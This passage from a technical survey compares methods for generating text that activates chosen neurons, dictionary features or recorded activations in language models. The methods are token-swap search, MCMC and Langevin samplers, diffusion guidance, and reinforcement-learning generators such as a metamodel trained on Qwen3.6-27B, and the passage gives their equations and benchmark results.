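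GCG and EPO also ran for only 50 iterations and evaluated at most 9,600 candidates per feature, an eighth as many as in a run by Thompson and colleagues. ADAPT's lead shows that it works well in short searches. In longer ones, EPO's restarts might narrow the gap, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

Cardoso and colleagues also used ADAPT to activate two features at the same token, combining their activations with the formula from the Wonder Woman search. One feature responds to text about Marvel films and the other to descriptions of magnets. The best prompt contained the words "Stark magnet", in which "Stark", a Marvel character's surname, provides the context for "magnet". The approach worked when one feature needed a particular token and the other a broad context, and in this case it also worked with two broad features. It could fail when both features required particular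 tokens, because one token cannot be two different words.

### Matching a recorded activation

Token-swap search did much worse when De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave it a different kind of target. They recorded 64 activations of Qwen3.6-27B at random positions in web text and used each method to look for text that would reproduce them. GCG and EPO each started from 32 random tokens and evaluated about 76,000 candidates per target. GCG's centred cosine averaged 0.390 and EPO's averaged 0.396. A search through 10 million tokens of web text averaged about 0.56 on the same targets, and beat EPO on 88% of them and GCG on 80%. A single text from the generator the researchers trained averaged 0.746.

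The target probably explains most of this. A dictionary feature is meant to stand for one thing, so finding the right word may be nearly enough, whereas a recorded activation reflects the topic, the grammar and the position in the sentence all at once. One of the passages was about writing literary essays and stopped just after the first word of a new sentence, "In". EPO's best string contained "In literature. Inherent in the word literature is" and reached 0.61, close to the 0.66 of the best corpus passage. For a passage about research on solar energy, EPO's best string mentioned a "future research agenda" and reached only 0.45, compared with 0.58 for the corpus. In both cases EPO found some of the content but could not assemble it into a similar passage by changing one token at a time.

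The set-up also put swapping at a disadvantage, because each target got only one random start and both searches maximized the raw cosine, while the comparison used the centred cosine. Several starts from model-written text might have narrowed the gap. Still, a method that works on dictionary features will not necessarily work on arbitrary directions, so the guided generators would need tests on both.

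## Energy-based sampling of whole texts

Like token-swap search, energy-based sampling starts from a complete text and revises it, but it sometimes accepts a revision that makes the text worse. With the right acceptance rule, the texts it visits follow the tilted distribution, so a long run can return weak and medium examples as well as strong ones. Researchers have used such samplers to control sentiment, toxicity and keywords, but no published experiment appears to have applied one to a neuron or dictionary feature. The comparison by Cardoso and colleagues does not include any of these samplers, so we can only infer how they would behave on features.

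### Energy and the acceptance rule

The energy of a text combines its log probability and its activation:

$$E(x) = -\log p(x) - \beta f(x)$$

The tilted distribution is then $\pi_\beta(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, so texts with lower energy are more probable. At $\beta = 1$, the toy texts A to D have energies of 0.11, 0.41, −0.29 and −1.09.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples from such a distribution without computing $Z$. It builds a chain of texts in which each text is a random revision of the one before. A proposal distribution $q$ suggests a new text $x'$, and the Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts it with probability

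$$\alpha(x' \mid x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi_\beta(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{\pi_\beta(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

If the rule rejects $x'$, the chain stays at $x$ and counts $x$ as a sample again. $Z$ cancels from the ratio, and the two $q$ terms correct for a proposal distribution that produces some texts more often than others.

Suppose the toy chain is at D and the proposal suggests C, and that proposals in both directions are equally likely. The move would raise the energy by 0.80, so the chain accepts it with probability $e^{-0.80} = 0.45$. It always accepts the reverse move. Under the tilted distribution, D has probability 0.507 and C has 0.227. Since $0.507 \times 0.448 = 0.227$, moves from D to C are as common as moves from C to D. This property is called detailed balance. If it holds for every pair of texts, and the chain can reach every text and does not cycle, the chain converges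 to the tilted distribution from any start. The number of steps it needs to get close is the mixing time.

### Greedy swapping as the zero-temperature limit

Changing the target to $e^{-E(x)/T}$ adds a temperature $T$ that controls how often the sampler accepts a rise in energy. At $T = 1$, it accepts the move from D to C 45% of the time. At $T = 0.1$, it accepts the move 0.03% of the time, and this rate approaches zero as $T$ does.

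GCG and EPO score a batch of token swaps and keep the best one. A sampler could instead pick from the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-E(x)/T}$. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the candidate with the lowest energy, the one a greedy search keeps. The correction for uneven proposals also stops mattering in this limit, because it stays finite while the energy term goes to zero or infinity. EPO's energy has $\beta = n/\lambda$, and GCG's has no log-probability term.

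In the toy example, lowering $T$ while $\beta$ stays at 0.5 leads to text A, the most probable text at that $\beta$, whereas raising $\beta$ leads to text D. At $T = 1$, even without EPO's restarts, a chain can leave a prompt that no single swap improves, though it may take a long time.

### Proposals from a masked language model

*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) uses BERT to revise a text one token at a time. Its sampler masks a random token, draws a replacement from BERT's predictions, and accepts or rejects the new text based on its energy. The energy is a weighted sum of scores from separate models, including a fluency score from BERT and an attribute score from a classifier. The sampler makes about 160 to 300 proposals for a 20-token text. Because the method needs only scores, an activation could replace the classifier's score. Measuring it would mean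 running each proposed text afresh through the model being studied, which requires neither gradients nor a tokenizer shared with BERT.

In a sentiment test on 20-token texts, an external classifier judged 66% of Mix and Match's outputs to be on target, compared with 58% of PPLM's, and human raters preferred Mix and Match for fluency 63% of the time. At 50 tokens, the raters slightly preferred PPLM. In the topic test, FUDGE used more topic words (1.45 against 1.21 on the study's score), but raters preferred the fluency of Mix and Match 64% of the time. Mix and Match took 8 seconds to generate a 20-token text, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE.

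Mireshghallah and colleagues also used the sampler to edit existing sentences, by adding a penalty for each changed token. It reversed the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews by changing two or three tokens on average. For example, it changed a "good selection" at "reasonable prices" to a "poor selection" at "high prices". To study a feature, one could start a chain from an activating passage, with the same penalty and a negative $\beta$, to search for a nearly identical passage that leaves the feature inactive. Such a passage would make a good control.

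### Langevin dynamics on soft tokens and embeddings

Most random edits to a text don't help, and a gradient can suggest better ones. Langevin dynamics takes small steps down the gradient of the energy and adds random noise to each step. It needs a continuous space, which text does not have. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, therefore replace each token with a vector $\tilde{y}_t$ that holds a score for every word in the vocabulary. As in the Gumbel-softmax searches, the language model receives a weighted average of word embeddings, with weights computed from these scores. The update is

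$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde{y}} E(\tilde{y}) + \epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the noise. After 2,000 steps, COLD converts the result to text from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's $k$ most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest score in $\tilde{y}_t$.

Langevin dynamics with step size $\eta$ and temperature $T$ uses noise with variance $2\eta T$. COLD's step size is 0.1, and its noise falls from 1 to 0.01 during a run. If these are standard deviations, the temperature falls from 5 to 0.0005, so the run ends as an optimization.

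Qin and colleagues tested COLD on tasks such as writing a sentence that contains given words. It covered 94.5% of the words, against 91.0% for a beam search designed for the task, but human raters found its sentences less fluent (2.07 against 2.53 out of 3). Another task was to rewrite a story's ending to fit a changed beginning while staying close to the original ending. Mix and Match did poorly on this task, and Qin and colleagues suggest that it got stuck near the original ending.

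Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, run the dynamics on the token embeddings themselves. Their method, MuCoLA, moves each vector back to the nearest real token's embedding after every step. It also replaces the fixed strength with a threshold. Adapted to a feature with a required activation $c$, the energy would be

$$E(x) = -\log p(x) + \lambda\,(c - f(x))$$

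The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as $\beta$. It rises while the activation is below $c$ and falls towards zero once the activation is above $c$. A researcher could, for example, set $c$ to half of each feature's corpus maximum instead of tuning a strength for each one.

In a toxicity test with 25 continuations per prompt, MuCoLA produced at least one toxic continuation for 8.8% of prompts, compared with 52.0% for GPT-2 alone and 37.1% for FUDGE. Perplexity rose only from 25.5 to 29.9. MuCoLA also beat COLD on the keyword task, with 99.7% coverage and a perplexity of 23.5, compared with 55.0 for COLD. But Kumar and colleagues found that MuCoLA was 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation and that many 50-token texts ended in repetition.

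### Gradient samplers that stay on real tokens

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that neither COLD nor MuCoLA samples from its stated target. COLD samples from a distribution over continuous vectors, which can be very different from the distribution over texts. MuCoLA projects each step of its chain onto real tokens but has no acceptance step to correct for the projection. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) also concludes that MuCoLA is not a valid MCMC method.

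Du and colleagues keep the gradient but propose only real tokens:

$$q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla E(x)^\top (x' - x) - \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert x' - x\rVert_p^p\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the texts' embeddings. The first term is the estimate that GCG uses for its shortlist. The second penalizes distant embeddings, where the estimate is least reliable, and $\alpha$ controls how far a proposal can move. The Metropolis-Hastings rule then corrects the remaining error. Their best version starts with proposals that can change several tokens at once and switches to single-token changes as the sentence forms.

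The sampler was tested on restaurant reviews for seven types of food, with 140 sentences per method. Its texts were about the right food 99% of the time, compared with 58% for MuCoLA and 30% for FUDGE. Its perplexity was 5.2, almost the same as the language model alone. Its texts were less varied, with a distinct 2-gram score of 0.44 compared with 0.56 for the language model alone, but some loss of variety is natural when every review has to be about a given food.

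*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) describes a method, DAB, that alternates between generating two texts. It first uses gradients to sample a guide text that satisfies the constraint but need not be fluent. The language model then writes a new text from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from that of the guide's token at the same position. The new text becomes the starting point for the next guide. The paper compares DAB with the earlier methods and with BOLT, which adds continuous bias vectors to the model's next-token scores.

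| Method | Positive sentiment | Sentiment perplexity | Contains keyword | Keyword perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLA | 0.84 | 34.8 | 100% | 475.3 |
| COLD | 0.52 | 15.9 | 100% | 242.0 |
| BOLT | 0.75 | 9.9 | 99.1% | 32.0 |
| DAB | 0.89 | 11.8 | 99.0% | 23.4 |

The sentiment column gives the average score from one of the external classifiers. MuCoLA's keyword perplexity is 20 times what Kumar and colleagues reported. The tasks differ, but a gap that large suggests these methods are sensitive to their set-up.

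Pynadath and Zhang found that DAB changed more tokens per step than BOLT and tried a wider variety of tokens at each position. They conclude that continuous methods explore poorly, while Qin and colleagues blamed poor exploration on discrete sampling. The two findings are compatible because discrete samplers differ in whether they use a gradient. Mix and Match doesn't, while DAB uses one to choose whole tokens.

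If the target is a feature, DAB's guide could activate it while the final text does not, because a token whose embedding is similar to that of a guide token may have no effect on the feature. DAB returns the text that best satisfies the constraint, so scoring each text in a fresh forward pass would detect this failure but not prevent it.

### Guiding a diffusion language model

A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over many steps, using the words on both sides. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (2026) links this kind of model to MCMC. Its method updates one token at a time, using a pretrained language model as the energy function and a Metropolis filter to accept or reject each update. Most guided masked diffusion models have no acceptance step. They provisionally complete the text, evaluate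 it with a reward model, and use the reward's gradient to adjust the scores of the masked tokens. The activation of a neuron or feature could serve as the reward. ContextBench used a diffusion model to rewrite prompts, but without this guidance.

Guidance takes a lot of compute because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the reward model. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found in *FastGuide* that one gradient can be used for several tokens, as long as the diffusion model updates its predictions after each token. This made generation up to 4.4 times faster at similar quality. Other methods avoid gradients, such as the reward-guided tree search that *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares with best-of-n and a form of sequential Monte Carlo. That paper's compute measure leaves out the reward model. When the goal is to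 activate a feature, the reward model is the subject model, which may be larger than the generator, so the measure could miss most of the compute.

In the usual set-up, tokens stay fixed once the model has filled them in, so a poor early choice remains in the text. An MCMC sampler can revise such a choice later.

### Flat energy while the feature is off

When a dictionary feature is inactive, $f(x) = 0$ and the energy is just $-\log p(x)$, so the sampler produces ordinary text with no tendency to move towards text that activates the feature. This kind of sampling is also less efficient than writing new texts. The subject model may have to process all 32 tokens of a text again to test one new token, while a generator could write 32 new tokens with similar compute.

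If the score $f(x)$ is the maximum activation over tokens, the usual remedy is to replace it in the energy with $u(x)$, the maximum value before the cut-off. For a ReLU feature, $f(x) = u(x)$ whenever the feature is active, so the replacement does not change the relative probabilities of activating texts. It only makes inactive texts less likely, especially those further below the cut-off, which helps guide the chain towards activating texts. This equivalence fails for TopK features, and overlapping features can lead the chain towards the wrong texts, as they do in other methods.

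The chain can also start from an activating text, such as a corpus passage or the result of a token-swap search. The early samples will then be variations on that text.

### When soft tokens activate the feature but the text does not

COLD computes its energy on blends of tokens, but the feature has to activate on real tokens. The difference between its activation on the blends and on the real tokens is the rounding gap. Suppose a feature responds to both "for example" and "such as". The soft text might give "such" a weight of 0.52 and "for" 0.48 at one position, then "example" 0.55 and "as" 0.45 at the next. This blend contains about half of each trigger and may activate the feature. Taking the token with the largest weight at each position gives "such example", which may not activate it at all.

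COLD's conversion step mainly protects fluency. If "as" is among the likely words after "such" and "example" is not, the result is "such as", which happens to work here. But Qin and colleagues used values of $k$ between 2 and 5, and a rare trigger like "exmaple" would almost never be among so few candidates. They sometimes added the required keywords to the candidates, which isn't possible when the trigger is unknown. A larger $k$ lets more unusual words through but makes the text less fluent. On one task, the average grammar rating fell from 4.38 out of 5 at $k = 2$ to 3.80 at $k = 100$.

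MuCoLA's projection addresses the gap more directly. Kumar and colleagues found that most low-energy results were garbled without it. But if a step is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other embedding, the projection returns the vector to the token it came from. A step therefore has to be long to change a token, and the gradient is poor at predicting the effect of a long step.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, describe the same dilemma as two errors. If the reward model reads the average embedding $e_{\text{soft}}$, its input may be far from any real token. If it reads a sampled token $e_{\text{hard}}$ instead, the gradient comes from a different point than the one being updated. Their method, EntRGi, mixes the two:

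$$e = (1 - w)\, e_{\text{soft}} + w\, e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the token probabilities at that position and $K$ is the vocabulary size. The input is mostly a real token when the probabilities are nearly uniform, and mostly the average when one token has nearly all the probability. Tejaswi and colleagues report better results than with sampled tokens alone. For a feature, though, a blend of even two tokens could be a problem. With equal weights on two tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, $w$ is $0.69/10.8 \approx 0.06$, so the input is 94% blend.

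Guidance can also make neighbouring tokens incompatible. Thaker and colleagues counted pairs of tokens that a diffusion model would fill in together and in which choosing the first made the second much less likely. Guidance raised the average number of such pairs per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47. This could disrupt a trigger that spans several tokens.

### Slow movement between triggers

Samplers that stay on real tokens have no rounding gap, but they can still stay on one trigger for a whole run. In the earlier example, "oboe" and "lute" are two swaps apart. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on both and 0 on the half-changed words in between. Even if the half-changed text were equally probable under the language model, a chain at $\beta = 1$ would accept the first swap only once in $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ proposals. At $\beta = 2$, it would take about 9 million. Using the value before the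 cut-off makes leaving even harder. If the half-changed text has $u = -3$, the chain at $\beta = 1$ would need about 60,000 proposals.

In practice, the half-changed text is also less fluent, so the log-probability term raises the barrier further. To test whether a fluency penalty might smooth the search, Cardoso and colleagues added penalties of several strengths to GCG on 50 mostly difficult features. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. Some drop is expected when a search has two goals, but the result gives no sign that fluency helps a search get past the barrier.

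One way past the barrier is to rewrite several tokens at once. For example, the sampler could cut the text at a random point and have the subject model write a new ending of the same length. The language model's probabilities then cancel from the acceptance rule, leaving

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; e^{\beta (f(x') - f(x))}\right\}$$

Such a move can replace "oboe" with "lute" in one step, but a new ending will rarely contain any trigger of a rare feature.

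Parallel tempering runs several chains at different temperatures and lets them exchange states. Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, added it to a gradient-based sampler that is prone to getting trapped. Chains at high temperature cross barriers easily and pass what they find to the colder ones. Liang and colleagues tested it on synthetic problems and small energy-based models but not on text. Their hottest chain ignores the energy altogether, which for text would mean random tokens. For a feature, it makes more sense to vary only $\beta$, so that the chain at $\beta = 0$ writes ordinary text. If chains at strengths $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ hold texts $x$ and $y$, they exchange them with probability

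$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(\beta_1 - \beta_2)(f(y) - f(x))}\right\}$$

A chain at $\beta = 2$ with an activation of 5 would always swap texts with a chain at $\beta = 1$ that has reached an activation of 8.

The strengths need careful spacing. Suppose the feature that fires in about one in 3,100 texts of 32 tokens always has an activation of 8 when it fires. Activating texts then make up about 2% of the tilted distribution at $\beta = 0.5$, 49% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 1.5$. Most of the change happens in a narrow range, so that range needs several chains, each of which requires more computation. One chain also has to find each trigger before it can pass to the others.

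## Training a generator with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights until it tends to write text that activates the target. Most of the search therefore happens during training, whereas energy-based samplers start a new search for every feature. After training, producing a new text takes about as much compute as ordinary generation. Researchers have also tested this approach directly on dictionary features and other internal directions.

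### Using the activation as a reward

Let $\pi_\theta$ be a generator with weights $\theta$. The aim is to raise the average activation of its texts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[f(x)\right]$$

Choosing a token is a discrete step, so no gradient can flow back from the activation through the text to the weights. But the probability of the text does have a gradient, and that is enough:

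$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(f(x) - b\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. The baseline $b$, usually the average score of a batch, makes the estimate less noisy. The generator writes a batch of texts, and the subject model scores each one in a separate, clean forward pass. The update makes the above-average texts more likely and the others less likely.

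Suppose a batch of eight texts has activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 6. The average is 1, so the update pushes up the probability of the text with activation 6 with weight 5 and the text with activation 2 with weight 1, and pushes down the probability of each inactive text with weight 1.

Training the generator requires only scores from the subject model, so the two models can use different tokenizers. The subject model scores real tokens, so there is no gap between the score of a continuous input and the score of the tokens it is rounded to. The generator also can't raise its score by altering hidden states, as PPLM can, because the subject model reads only the text.

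However, if all eight texts score zero, none differs from the average, so the update is zero. For the feature that fires in about one in 3,100 texts, only about one batch in 390 would contain a text that activates it. One remedy is to reward the value before the cut-off or the cosine similarity. Another is to train the generator on activating passages first, so that it starts out producing activating texts much more often.

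### Why reward alone favours a single text

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a generator gets the highest average reward by always writing the highest-scoring text. In the toy example with texts A to D, that text is D. Better exploration would not change this, because always writing D is the correct solution to the stated problem.

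Training can narrow the output even when several texts are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified generator that has a separate adjustable score for each possible outcome. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

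Suppose a feature activates at 8 on both "oboe" and "lute". The generator writes "oboe" in 2% of its texts and "lute" in 1%, and the rest score zero. The average reward is 0.24, so $a$ is 7.76 for both words. But the term for "oboe" is $0.02 \times 7.76 = 0.155$ and the term for "lute" is half that, so the gap between their probabilities widens. The gap grows more slowly once the two words fill most of the output, because the average reward is then close to 8.

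A real network shares its weights across texts and may behave differently. But in a test on a small grid with four equally good regions, a model trained with a standard method put most of its probability on one of them. Sinha and colleagues corrected this by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the batch. For a feature, one could treat the word on which it fires as the outcome, so that a rare trigger gets a larger reward than a common one.

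### How a KL penalty leads to the tilted distribution

The usual safeguard is to penalize the generator for moving away from the original language model $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[f(x)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

Korbak and colleagues use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of the strength in this formula. To find the best generator, multiply the objective by $\beta$ and write out the divergence:

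$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(x)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}}{\pi(x)} = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The last step uses $p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)} = Z\,\pi_\beta(x)$. Since $\log Z$ does not depend on the generator, the objective is highest when the last divergence is zero, which happens only when the generator equals the tilted distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity.

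In the toy example at $\beta = 1$, the original language model scores 0.23 on this objective. A generator that always writes D gets an activation of 8 minus a penalty of 6.91, so it scores 1.09. The tilted distribution scores $\log 5.882 = 1.77$, the highest possible.

The penalty is large for a rare feature. A generator that writes only activating texts, in the same relative proportions as the language model, diverges from that model by $\log 3{,}100$, or about 8 nats. If the feature's activation is 8 whenever it fires, the reward and the penalty nearly cancel at $\beta = 1$, so activating texts make up about half of the tilted distribution.

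The result describes the best possible generator, but a trained one may cover only part of the tilted distribution. Suppose half of that distribution is text about oboes and half is text about lutes. A generator that writes only the oboe half has a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so the training objective penalizes the omission only slightly. The opposite divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi)$, would be infinite. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning uses the first direction because it requires samples only from the generator, while the second would require samples from the tilted distribution.

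### One feature or any direction

The simplest design trains a separate generator for each feature. This is rarely worthwhile for labelling features, because training has to find many activating texts to succeed, and a researcher usually needs only a few. It makes more sense for someone who wants thousands of samples for one feature, for example to estimate how its triggers are distributed.

The alternative is to give the generator the feature's direction $v$ as an input, and to train it on many directions at once:

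$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid v)}\left[s(v, x)\right]$$

Here $s(v, x)$ measures how well the text matches the direction. After training the generator once, we only need to sample from it to find text for a new feature. What it learns from one direction can help with similar directions, including those without example passages. However, the generator has to learn to interpret directions, and it can misinterpret some of them.

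### InversionView: learning to reconstruct the input

An earlier method also generated text from a vector, but without reinforcement learning. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, start from the idea that an activation's information content is whatever its possible inputs have in common. For an activation $z$ recorded from some input, they define a set of inputs that lead to nearly the same activation:

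$$B = \left\{x : D\left(h(x), z\right) \le \epsilon\right\}$$

$h(x)$ is the activation that the input $x$ produces, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold, such as 0.1. To sample from this set, they recorded inputs and their activations, then trained a small transformer, the decoder, to reproduce each input from its activation. Because this training makes the decoder more likely to produce the exact original, they raised the sampling temperature and added noise to the activation to get more varied texts. They then ran each sample through the original model to check whether it belonged to the set.

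In one test, the samples showed which information a small transformer kept and which it dropped as it counted how often a given letter occurred in a string. For a string with three g's, the activation before the first MLP layer identified the letter but not the exact count, since some strings with four g's were just as close. After that layer, only strings with three g's were within the threshold. In the next layer, strings with three c's or three m's were also within it.

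Reconstruction has two drawbacks as a training objective for activating features. It penalizes text that differs from the original, even if the text produces the same activation. It also needs an original text, which a dictionary direction doesn't have. A corpus passage that activates the direction can serve as the original, but the decoder then learns to imitate the corpus rather than to produce text that activates the direction more strongly.

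### Training the metamodel

De Schamphelaere and colleagues start with this kind of decoder and then train it on the activations its texts produce. They call the result a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). They know of no earlier generator that takes an arbitrary direction and learns from the activations its own texts produce in the subject model.

The subject model is Qwen3.6-27B, and the target directions come from its residual stream after layer 42. The generator starts as a copy of the same model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second transformer block the direction is added to the residual stream at that token:

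$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the vector $r$ already there. The generator then writes text in the ordinary way.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues first trained the generator with supervised learning on 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. In half of the pairs, the direction was an activation from English web text, paired with the text that produced it. In the other half, the direction came from a dictionary of about 2 million features, paired with a corpus passage that strongly activates the feature. Half of these dictionary directions were encoder directions, which measure features, and half were decoder directions, which rebuild the activation.

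The second stage consisted of 300 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step used 2,048 directions, again half from recorded activations and half from the dictionary, and the generator wrote eight texts for each. The reward was

$$R(v, x) = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{last 16 tokens}} \cos\left(v, h_t(x)\right) - 0.00025 \times \max(0,\, n - 8)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $h_t(x)$ comes from the unmodified subject model. The update compared rewards between texts for the same direction and dropped groups in which all eight were equal. In total, the generator wrote about 4.9 million texts, roughly as many as 64 of the 300-iteration EPO runs on Pythia-12B evaluated.

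The reward includes no KL penalty, and its length penalty takes only 0.014 from a 64-token text. By the argument of Korbak and colleagues, the best generator under this reward would write a single text for each direction. Short training and the use of recorded activations probably prevented this. Training drew about 614,000 directions from a pool of 941,000, so the generator had little opportunity to memorize one text for each. When the direction is a recorded activation, the reward also favours natural text, because the original passage has a cosine of 1. A dictionary direction is not guaranteed to have a natural passage that matches it this well.

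### Matching recorded activations

The main test used 486 activations recorded from web text that the generator had not seen in training. The scores are centred cosines.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, given the direction, best of 8 | 0.191 |
| Search through 10 million tokens | 0.572 |
| Trained generator, one text | 0.759 |
| Trained generator, best of 8 | 0.822 |
| Trained generator, best of 64 | 0.850 |

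A single generated text beat the corpus search on 92% of the targets, and the best of eight beat it on 97%. Giving the untrained model the direction barely raised its score, so the ability to interpret directions came almost entirely from training.

One target came from an article about breast milk, at the words "milk from different mothers contained". The generator's text, which included the phrase "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria", scored 0.88, while the best corpus passage scored 0.47. The generated text changed the subject slightly, from milk to gut bacteria, but kept the grammar, the type of study and the position in the sentence.

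It is not clear how much of this success came from reinforcement learning, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare the final generator with one given the same amount of supervised training alone.

The generator also cannot match every direction. On 512 random directions, its texts had an average cosine of only 0.049. This is probably due more to the directions than to the generator, since a scan of 320 million tokens for 16 random directions found an average peak cosine of only 0.065. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, most directions may not align closely with any activation that text produces.

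### Activating dictionary features

The test on dictionary features used 512 features from a dictionary of 131,072 that was not used in training. The generator received each feature's encoder direction. The table groups the features by how often they fire in the corpus, and its last column gives the median activation ratio.

| Features | Fired, 1 text | Fired, best of 8 | Fired, best of 64 | Activation ratio, best of 8 |
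|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% | 0.23 |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% | 0.94 |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Most frequent quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% | 0.89 |
| All | 83% | 89% | 94% | 0.88 |

With eight texts, the generator exceeded the corpus maximum on about 30% of the features, and 6.5% of the features never fired in 64 texts. The generator therefore activates most features but usually falls a little short of the strongest corpus passage. The shortfall may be partly due to the reward, which was the cosine and so ignored the length of the residual stream vector.

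For a feature that responds to the word "perpetuate", the strongest generated text reached an activation of 25.1, compared with a corpus maximum of 26.9. Two of the four strongest generated texts were about earthquakes and faults, a subject absent from the four strongest corpus passages. A reader who saw only the generated texts might think the feature was related to geology.

The success rate also depends on the dictionary. De Schamphelaere and colleagues repeated the test on 512 held-out features from the 2-million-feature dictionary that had supplied the training directions. With eight encoder-guided texts per feature, the generator succeeded about 46% of the time overall, with 18% for the quarter of features that fire least often and 79% for the quarter that fire most often. The researchers suggest that features in larger dictionaries are narrower and so harder to activate, but the experiment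 does not test this explanation.

### Which features it fails to activate

In a larger sample of 1,998 features from the smaller dictionary, the generator failed to activate 11.6% with eight texts per feature. Failures were concentrated among the rarest fifth of features. The generator activated 42% of the features in the rarest tenth and 74% in the next, compared with 91% to 98% in each of the other tenths.

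Rarity does not mean that activating text was hard to find. The features that the generator failed to activate fired a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 60.8 million tokens, and their median peak was 8.6 times the threshold. The kind of feature also made a large difference:

| What the feature responds to | Features | Not activated |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed template | 167 | 37.7% |
| A copy of earlier text | 32 | 34.4% |
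| Numbers | 55 | 27.3% |
| A position in a list or table | 103 | 25.2% |
| A named entity | 120 | 14.2% |
| A word | 818 | 4.5% |
| A topic | 191 | 1.6% |

The token on which a feature peaks did not predict failure. The generator failed 10.6% of the time on features that peak on punctuation, digits or whitespace, about the same as on the rest. But it failed 56.8% of the time on features that depend on where whitespace occurs. Activating such a feature requires the right structure around the token, and the direction does not seem to give the generator enough information about that structure. When the generator failed, it usually wrote coherent text about something related.

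De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that some features would be hard for any model that sees only the direction. The prompted writer's success supports part of this, because it shows that the missing information is in corpus passages. If the conjecture is right, other models that read directions should also fail on the same features, but the researchers have not tested this.

They tried training the generator further on passages that activate the difficult features. In one attempt, it learned to activate 26 features it had previously missed but lost 304 others, raising the failure rate from 11.6% to 25.5%. In a second attempt, mixing in features it already handled reduced the losses but did not help it activate more of the missed features. All of these attempts used supervised training, so more reinforcement learning on difficult features might still work better.

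### Transfer to other languages and directions

Although the generator trained only on English web text and features from an English dictionary, it also worked on other material. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on activations from 21 sources, including web text in eight languages, eight programming languages and four collections of mathematics. For each source, they compared the best of eight generated texts with the result of a search through up to 10 million tokens from that source. The generator did better on 12 sources and worse on seven, with no clear difference on the other two. It scored 0.80 on Russian, against 0.67 for the search, but 0.75 on Hindi, against 0.79.

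Its largest losses were on Lean and Isabelle, two formal proof languages. Near-copies may explain part of this, since 31% of the Lean target passages and 38% of the Isabelle target passages also appeared word for word in the search corpus. High-scoring text also isn't always in the right language. An automatic classifier recognized only 36% of the best texts for Greek targets as Greek, compared with 84% of the best corpus passages.

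De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested the generator on steering vectors, which it had not been trained on. For each of 334 concepts, they built a vector from the difference between texts with and without the concept. They then showed a language model eight texts generated for the vector and asked it to pick the concept from ten choices. It was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% when it was shown the best corpus passages. For vectors about code and mathematics, accuracy fell to 69.5% and 42.1%.

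Concepts about form caused some of the errors. For a "structured lists" vector, all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were about politics, so the judge chose a concept that matched the content.

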